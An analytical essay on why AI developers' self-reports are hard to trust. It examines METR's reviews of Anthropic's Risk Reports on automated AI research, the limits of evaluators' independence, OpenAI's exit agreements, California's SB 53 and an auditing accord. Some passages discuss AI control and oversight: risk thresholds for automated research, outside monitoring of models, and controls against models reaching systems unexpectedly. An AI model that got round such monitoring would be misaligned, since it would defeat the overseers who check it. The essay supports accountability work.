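| After Anthropic contacted the five | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As summarised in the Risk Report | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The published sentence was "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR judged this inaccurate. It suggested writing that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

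A similar shortcut by Wright and colleagues made the food-service company's staff seem to disagree, whereas Anthropic's made its staff seem unanimous.

One missing answer out of 16 changes little by itself. Leaving out the first answers matters more, because people who read only the Risk Report would not learn that nearly a third of the respondents initially chose something higher. Those five may well have misunderstood the question. If so, some of the other 11, whom nobody asked about this, may have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant.

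Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it summarized the survey's question about modest scaffolding improvements. An employee who doubted that modest changes would be enough might have been more optimistic about a large engineering effort. METR thought the omission made the report slightly overstate the result.

METR published two versions of its review on 8 May 2026. The original covers the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version drops the objections about the missing answer and the missing word, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. METR reports a significant problem in the original but rates the information Anthropic provided as sufficient in the updated version. METR advised readers to use the original, which is sensible because the updated version doesn't mention the miscounted answer until the appendix.

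### What "unlikely" could mean

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as one who put it at 45%. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence. METR rated this a significant problem and recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

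The form fit the threshold Anthropic had chosen, but "probably not" is a weak basis for calling a risk very low. Anthropic could reply that replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating all research, so the chance of the dangerous outcome must be lower than the chance the respondents had in mind. That is true of full automation, but METR pointed out that the danger could arise without it. If models did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of research.

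METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before they automated, say, dangerous work in biology. METR thought this was probably right but found no evidence for it in the report.

### Leading words and one-sided follow-up

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read in its first sentence that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 is the level above the protections Opus 4.6 had at the time, so respondents could guess which answers would create more work for the company. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

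METR rated the wording a minor problem and did not think it inappropriate to state the survey's purpose. The table's label seems worse than the title, which leaves both answers open, because respondents can see from the label what their employer expects. Everyone saw the same label, so adding respondents would not remove any bias it caused.

The follow-up could distort the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 employees really believe that the model meets the threshold and 12 do not, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three believers and three doubters then give a high answer. If everyone whom the company asks again answers correctly, the final count depends on whom it asks:

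| Whom the company asks again | Final number of high answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
| Everyone | 4 (correct) |
| Only those with high answers | 3 |
| Only those with low answers | 7 |

The transparency index has the same weakness when companies dispute only the points they failed to get. Anthropic could have avoided this weakness in its survey by following Moore's advice to check both "yes" and "no" answers, which would have taken only 11 more messages.

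In this example, the one-sided check misses one believer in four. The final count at Anthropic was zero, and a one-sided check alone is unlikely to have missed many believers. At the same error rate, the chance that two believers would both misread the question and so escape the follow-up is only 1 in 16.

Pressure would be more damaging, because it could turn a correct high answer into a low one. An employee may find it harder to stand by an awkward forecast in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR raised this possibility but said it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. METR had seen only the company's summaries of those conversations, and it rated the problem as minor.

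### Were these the right 16 people?

METR also listed the small sample as a minor weakness. Even if Anthropic had drawn the 16 at random and none had believed that the model met the threshold, as many as 17% of all its technical staff might have believed it. At that share, a random sample of 16 would contain no believers about one time in 20 (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The sample was not random, because Anthropic had deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance teams.

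Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, who reported larger productivity gains. A broader group better shows the average employee's experience. But the question about replacing an L4 concerned what the model could do with improved tools, and the heaviest users may know most about that. In Van Bruggen and colleagues' business game, the best estimate came from relying almost entirely on the most confident player. For a question about a model's limits, a few people who have spent weeks trying to find them may be a better choice than a representative sample of staff.

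METR had a related objection, which it rated as significant. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted judgements of a model's upper limits by people who had hardly used it. Some of the 16 had also based their answers partly on earlier versions of Opus 4.6. METR recommended that Anthropic report how long respondents had used the model and what kind of access they had.

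The respondents' explanations may be better evidence than their votes. An employee who has watched the model lose track of a week-long project can report what they saw, but has to guess at a probability for the next three months. Anthropic could have strengthened its case by publishing more of these observations.

### A conclusion that METR shared

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

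METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original Risk Report. Months of public use reassured METR in May, but they had not yet happened when Anthropic made its judgement in February. A company needs good evidence before it releases a model, and much of the evidence here came after the release. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

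METR also gave Anthropic credit for privately sharing examples of the model's mistakes and data on the model's use inside the company. These provided meaningful further evidence of low risk, and the published summaries generally matched the private information. Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer, which is a good sign of the company's candour, but METR depended on Anthropic for the facts it needed to find the error.

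### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next Risk Report, in August, described a more advanced stage of automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic used a doubling as an early warning threshold.

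According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

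Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. But a reader who sees "not yet by a factor of 2" may imagine 1.5, and would not guess that the company considered it plausible that it had passed the threshold. The public version could sound more reassuring than the private one without anyone at Anthropic misstating a number.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could say this because it had spent the autumn inside Anthropic measuring the pace of research.

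### What Anthropic's internal data showed

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence came from a single score that combines many benchmarks, and the result depended on how METR analysed it:

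| Analysis of benchmark scores | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the earlier level. But researchers were already using AI during the earlier period, so the factor compared with having no AI at all should be higher. These estimates are too rough to say with confidence whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by more or less than a factor of two in July, though Anthropic's public wording put the factor below two.

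The evaluators also had staff polls to look at. In informal votes on Slack, the company's chat system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, as Brinsa reports. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is compatible with a much smaller effect on the company as a whole, because a project also includes waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. Suppose AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged:

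time needed = 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time

The whole project then goes about 1.8 times as fast. A company that published only the poll would greatly exaggerate its acceleration, even if every employee had answered correctly. So the question a company asks can matter as much as how honestly its staff answer. The employees in February were guessing about a replacement for a colleague, and those in October were rating their own speed. Neither group could observe how fast Anthropic as a whole was improving its models.

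### What readers were not allowed to see

In household surveys, the interviewer usually records whatever the respondent says, but companies have a release stage, when they decide which answers may leave the organisation. METR's findings had to pass through this stage at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

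Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, especially for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast, but it also suits a company with competitors. Without seeing the redacted material, readers can't judge how much of it would have helped other developers.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything would have let other experts try to interpret the redacted evidence, but it might not have settled the matter. METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

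Anthropic explained its general approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers would then get an outsider's partly supported statement instead of the company's unsupported one, and how much better that is depends on how independent the outsider is.

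### How independent was METR?

Anthropic's power over what METR published varied during 2026:

| METR's work | Could Anthropic stop publication? | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | Yes | Nothing |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | No, but it could withdraw beforehand | Some details, not always noted |
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Yes | Nothing |
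| Assessment of research speed | METR mentions only a right to redact | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic removed nothing from the two reviews it could have blocked but a great deal from the assessment, probably because the assessment drew on data about how the company trains its models, while the reviews mainly criticised arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their work as relatively lightweight.

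A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who fears it may soften the text in advance. METR still published serious criticism while Anthropic held a veto, calling a sentence in the Risk Report inaccurate and the evidence inadequate. Such findings deserve extra weight, as do a company's unflattering answers about itself. A favourable finding under a veto deserves less weight, because the company could have blocked an unfavourable one before readers saw it.

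The pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had different rules, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes openly. The companies could not veto the joint report, but each could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had left, readers would have seen a report on the other four without knowing that two had left. No company is known to have done so, but under these rules the public might never find out. When a company ignores the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, readers can see that it did not respond.

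The companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but an evaluator that hopes to work with the same companies again will find it hard to separate claims that aren't relevant enough from claims that aren't worth an argument with the company.

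METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, which private assessors of defence contractors have. It does receive access to models and free credits for using them. The access matters more to METR, because it could not do this kind of work without it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would have to stand aside from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the hardest to answer. The government can demand documents from defence contractors, as it did from MORSECORP, but METR has to ask, and Anthropic could decline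 individual requests even during the autumn assessment.

The social ties are harder to weigh. They might make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass friends, but they may also help it find out whom to ask. METR's published record does not suggest that it avoids conflict with Anthropic, since it disputed the company's account of its own research speed in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR employee Ajeya Cotra, who went further and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold.

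Anthropic changed some of the terms on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators with this kind of access might have read the messages to the five employees instead of a summary.

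Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can also request an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report. A reviewer chosen by the trust would depend less on the goodwill of the managers whose claims it was checking.

Some protections place very little burden on a company. While METR was reviewing the February report, Anthropic let it say publicly that the review was under way. If Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders would have noticed that a review they had heard about never appeared. Companies in a future pilot could agree to the same rule, which would still let them leave but would make their leaving visible to outsiders.

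## How a company differs from a household as the subject of a survey

Even an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic has to ask employees how the company works. The interviewers in India could compare a husband's account of his wife's work with her own, but a company can't give its own account to compare with an employee's. Willimack and Nichols point out in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* that a business "cannot respond for itself", so an employee has to act as its proxy. Willimack and Snijkers warn in *The Business Context and Its Implications for the Survey Response Process* that household survey techniques may need adapting for businesses, or may not work at all.

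### Four differences and their effect on error

The lack of a self-report makes bias harder to measure. Researchers who studied couples usually treated a person's own answer as the truth, so the gap between the two answers estimated the proxy's bias. With two informants at one company, and leaving random error aside, a researcher learns only this:

gap between answers = bias of first informant − bias of second informant

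If the chief executive and the head of safety both overstate the amount of testing by a fifth, their answers will match, and the researcher will need another check to find the error.

A company's practice also varies from team to team, so a single answer about it is already a summary. The Indian survey counted a wife as working if she had worked even one hour in the past week. A question about whether a developer tests its products before release needs a similar rule for combining the practices of its teams. Suppose six of a developer's eight product teams always test, and the two that never do serve 90% of its customers. Then 75% of the teams test, but only 10% of the customers use a tested product. Honest respondents could answer "mostly" or "rarely", and an analyst would mistake their disagreement for reporting error.

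A company's boundaries may also be unclear. Nearly all of Willimack and Nichols's respondents used the name and address on the mailing label to decide which part of the company to report on, whatever the Census Bureau had intended. When the label carried one firm's old name after a merger, the figures covered that firm alone. Surveys of AI developers have a similar problem, since the Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind while the transparency index scores Google.

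Knowledge in a large company is divided by role, so the person filling in the form must know which colleague or computer system has each answer. The question or answer can be misunderstood at each handover. If a question goes from a coordinator to the head of safety and then to an engineer, and the answer returns the same way, there are four handovers. If each preserves the meaning 95% of the time, the answer comes back intact about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

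Records can make a company's answer better than a household's. An accountant can look up last year's payroll, while the Tanzanian farmers had to remember their hours. Willimack and Nichols expect good data when a question follows accounting standards, the respondent can reach the figure, and someone can check the answer against published accounts. But companies keep records to run the business, satisfy regulators and follow those standards, so those records may lack what a survey asks for. Many of the large companies had no record of which county each of their sites was in. Likewise, an AI developer may know what it paid for outside testing but have no list of the unfixed problems that testers found.

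### From the company's records to the published answer

Sudman, Willimack and colleagues proposed a model of how companies answer surveys in 2000, and Willimack and Nichols set it out more fully in 2010. It has eight steps. Four of them (comprehension, retrieval, judgement and communication) come from an earlier model of how individuals answer questions, and the others describe what the organisation does before and after. Suppose a questionnaire asks an AI developer when outside testers first had access to its latest model:

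| Step | What might happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Record formation | Engineers log the date when they open the testers' accounts |
| 2. Choice of respondent | The head of policy gives the form to a new employee |
| 3. Priorities | A product launch comes first, so she has one afternoon for the form |
| 4. Comprehension | She takes "access" to begin when the testers sign their contract |
| 5. Retrieval | She cannot open the log, so a colleague sends her the contract |
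| 6. Judgement | She decides that its date is close enough |
| 7. Communication | The form accepts only a month, so she enters "April" |
| 8. Release | A lawyer changes "April" to "before release" |

The published answer is true, but the date is gone.

The model came from visits in 1998 and 1999 to 30 of the 1,100 largest US employers, out of 37 that the researchers had approached. They typically spent at least three hours with the staff who completed government surveys. The economic census takes place every five years, and the researchers rarely met anyone who had handled two in a row. Companies sometimes gave a form to a new employee as training. Newcomers relied on the previous form and their predecessor's notes, which kept the answers consistent but also repeated old mistakes. Google DeepMind's answer of "No changes since last year" to the questions on whistleblowing could repeat old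 mistakes in the same way.

The staff ranked requests from managers and investors first, followed by annual reports and tax filings. Government surveys came fifth of six, and data requests from outside government came last. A questionnaire from a non-profit or a university would therefore start with the lowest priority, although a company that expects a public grade may give it a higher one.

When a figure was missing from the records, respondents preferred to estimate it rather than leave the answer blank. A company that did not track revenue by location might divide the total in proportion to each location's payroll. If an analyst later found that locations with larger payrolls earned more, that pattern would come from the company's formula. On a safety questionnaire, an answer such as "most of them" may likewise be a guess by someone who has never counted.

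Before releasing the form, senior staff often checked it against the company's published figures and tried to reconcile any differences. This check catches mistakes in revenue. But when a survey asks about safety practice, the same check makes agreement between the answer and the company's website weak evidence for either, because someone may have changed the answer to match. The companies also trusted the Census Bureau to keep their data confidential, whereas the Future of Life Institute publishes every answer, so an AI developer has more reason to edit its answers.

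Willimack and Nichols warn that the companies they studied were not a random sample. The surveys they discussed asked mainly for numbers, and the two researchers leave open whether the model fits other kinds of question, which make up most of a safety questionnaire. Their evidence is also limited because it consists of companies' accounts of their own procedures, so it has some of the weaknesses the researchers describe.

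### Authority, capacity and motive

*Organizational Survey Nonresponse* (Tomaskovic-Devey, Leiter and Thompson, 1994) examines why some organisations do not answer surveys at all. In its account, a response depends on whether the person who receives the survey has the authority, capacity and motive to answer, all of which come from that person's place in the organisation.

A wife who answers questions about her own work normally needs nobody's permission and knows what she did. In a company, the authority to answer and the knowledge needed to answer often belong to different people. An engineer may know that a test was late but have no right to tell outsiders, while the head of policy may speak for the company without knowing about the delay. Addressing the form to the engineer may not solve this, because the company decides who replies. Willimack and Nichols cite research in which someone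 other than the intended recipient often completed the form.

Making a form shareable does not guarantee that specialists will see it. In interviews for the Census Bureau's *Coordinated Collection Report*, most company respondents had not used the online portal's delegation feature, though they may have asked colleagues by e-mail instead.

When a company leaves a survey question blank, the person responding may not have been allowed to answer, may not have known the answer, or may not have cared. Wrong answers can have similar causes, and even leaders' accounts of what they knew may conflict with the company's documents.

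### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to a passage Willison quotes from the report, they could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often likely to be worth millions of dollars.

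Gizmodo reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Vox then published leaked documents. According to Business Insider, one dated 10 April 2023 shows that Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company for employees' equity. Gizmodo says the papers that he and other executives signed put former employees' equity at risk.

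Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox, as quoted by Hasnain, reported that Kwon had signed a letter telling people with vested equity that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep it. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days.

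OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual.

OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity. If a questionnaire had asked whether it had ever done so, the company could truthfully have answered "no", and its share records would have confirmed the answer. But the threat of losing equity could still have kept people quiet, so the questionnaire's designer would have done better to ask for the exit papers.

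Former employees are the people most likely to contradict a company's official account, since they know how it works and no longer depend on it for a salary. An agreement that silences them removes these informants, and if the agreement is secret, outsiders don't know they are missing. Before May 2024, an outsider might have taken the lack of criticism from former OpenAI staff as a sign that they had no complaints.

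### Ignorance or concealment?

Altman's statement could be true even though he signed the papers. Executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. He may also have known that the company could take back equity, but not that staff were using this as a threat. "This" in his sentence could refer to the clause or to the threat. Kwon's account is harder to reconcile with his letter, which stated the condition plainly, although people also sign standard letters without reading them.

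In a 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). This is one informant's claim about another's knowledge. Markov had worked inside the company, but he now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration was part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

An outsider has trouble deciding such cases because honest and dishonest people often produce the same evidence. Suppose an executive is equally likely to have known about a practice or not, and that 95% of executives who did not know would say so, while 80% of those who did know would claim they had not. A denial then lowers the probability that this executive knew only from 50% to 46%. Suppose also that 90% of executives who knew had signed a document mentioning the practice, as had 50% of those who did not. If this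 executive signed it too, the probability rises from 46% to 60%, which is not enough to settle the matter.

A dated message explaining the practice to the executive would be much better evidence, because few people who did not know about the practice would have replied to one. The consultant's report was this kind of evidence at MORSECORP. Outsiders who send questionnaires to AI developers cannot demand such documents, so they must rely on something else to make a wrong answer damaging to the developer.

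### California's law on false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also forbids certain false or misleading statements. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

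| | What SB 53 covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations; for statements about a framework, only those that also have annual revenue above $500 million | Developers that use less computing power, however capable their models |
| Statements | Materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about following the framework | Silence, most other subjects, and reasonable statements in good faith |
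| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, if the state's Attorney General sues | Suits by private citizens to collect the penalty |
| Whistleblowers | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report serious dangers or violations | Contractors, and reports to journalists or external evaluators |

The ban on false statements extends beyond official filings. It would appear to apply if a large developer wrongly told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework, though the developer could skip the institute's question without penalty.

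The good-faith exception requires a statement to be honest and reasonable. A respondent who never asked the safety team may have been honest, but the Attorney General could argue that not asking was unreasonable. This gives companies a reason to check before they answer. But the law is harder to apply to vague answers such as "most of them", which are difficult to prove false.

The $1 million penalty is also small for companies of this size, since one with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in less than 18 hours. It is less than a quarter of what MORSECORP paid, though several false statements might count as several violations. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

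The whistleblower rules may matter more than the fine, because someone inside the company has to notice a false statement. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers the protections only a partial success overall, but calls employees' new ability to report false statements about a framework to the authorities a major success. Employees outside the safety teams can still report violations under an older California law, but they lack SB 53's specific protection for reporting a serious danger that may not violate any law. Luskin (2025) criticises the whistleblower provisions but welcomes the requirement that companies inform employees of their rights.

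Large developers must also let these safety employees report concerns anonymously and update them every month on any investigation. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish a yearly summary of the reports that reach the state. The summary will combine the companies' figures, so readers will not be able to tell which developer's staff complained. Unlike Kevin Berich at MORSECORP, an employee who exposes a false statement gets no share of the penalty, though one who wins a retaliation lawsuit may recover legal fees.

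Under SB 53, a developer that removes confidential passages from a document it must publish also has to keep the full version for five years. It has to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. An investigator could later compare the published version with the full one.

### Auditors by 31 December

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an independent audit of their claims. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since promised the White House that they will hire auditors, in an accord they signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its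 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on the first ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of that month, each company is to set up a safety team and engage an outside auditor, both of which will monitor its models. The companies must also announce by then how they will introduce controls, including some to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

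Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. None of the published deadlines requires a company to release its auditor's findings either. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai did not sign.

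The commitment could still be valuable, because an auditor can read documents that a company will not publish, which no survey organisation can do. But an auditor hired to monitor models will not necessarily check what the company tells outsiders about its practices. Whether the auditors improve company self-reports depends on their contracts, and above all on whether the contracts let them compare public answers with internal records and report the differences.

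### One question redesigned

Auditors and prosecutors can do little with an answer such as "substantially implemented". A questionnaire could replace "Is your safety framework fully implemented?" with eight items about one model on one date, for example the most capable model staff were using on 1 March 2027.

| Item | Who answers | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which version of the framework applied, and since when? | Head of policy | Framework and list of changes |
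| 2. For each risk threshold, when did staff last test the model, and did it reach the threshold? | Head of model evaluation | Test reports |
| 3. For each safeguard in the framework, does this model require it, when did it start operating, and when did staff last test it? | Head of safeguards | Operating logs and test records |
| 4. When did broad internal use begin, and who approved it? | Head of research | Signed approval and access log |
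| 5. When did each external evaluator start and finish testing? | Manager of external testing | Contracts and access logs |
| 6. When did a team last test the protection of the model's weights, and which weaknesses remain? | Head of security | Test report and list of open weaknesses |
| 7. When did staff last rehearse withdrawing the model, and how long did it take? | Head of incident response | Rehearsal record |
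| 8. Which of the framework's requirements did the company miss or waive in the past 12 months? | Head of compliance | Register of exceptions |

Most of the items cover subjects that SB 53 already requires a framework to address, such as thresholds, security and internal use. Item 3 removes the ambiguity that let one imaginary company honestly give any of three answers. That company would list 20 safeguards, mark 12 as required for the current model, and give starting dates for 14 and test dates for 9. Readers could then calculate whichever share they cared about.

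Each item should also offer separate answers for respondents who don't give a date. "We have not done this" describes the company's practice, "I do not know, but this colleague should" indicates that the respondent lacks the knowledge to answer, and "the company will not release this" indicates that the respondent lacks the authority. A respondent could still claim ignorance to hide something, but an auditor could then ask the named colleague.

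Each person would sign their own answer before the policy and legal departments saw it, and the company would keep that version. If a lawyer later changed "14 April" to "before release", an auditor could see the change. The public form would give the title and date of each document, and the auditor would read the confidential ones.

The auditor can check just a sample of the answers. Suppose the auditor picks three of the eight items at random after the company has submitted its answers. If only one answer lacks support, the chance of catching it is 3 in 8. If four lack support, the chance of catching at least one is 93%, so even a small check is likely to expose widespread exaggeration. The check won't show whether the safeguards work; for that, the auditor would have to repeat some of the tests.

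Some companies will not have all the documents. The businesses that Willimack and Nichols visited asked for advance notice of surveys so they could plan for the work. If a survey organisation publishes these items a year ahead, a company without a register of exceptions will have time to start one.
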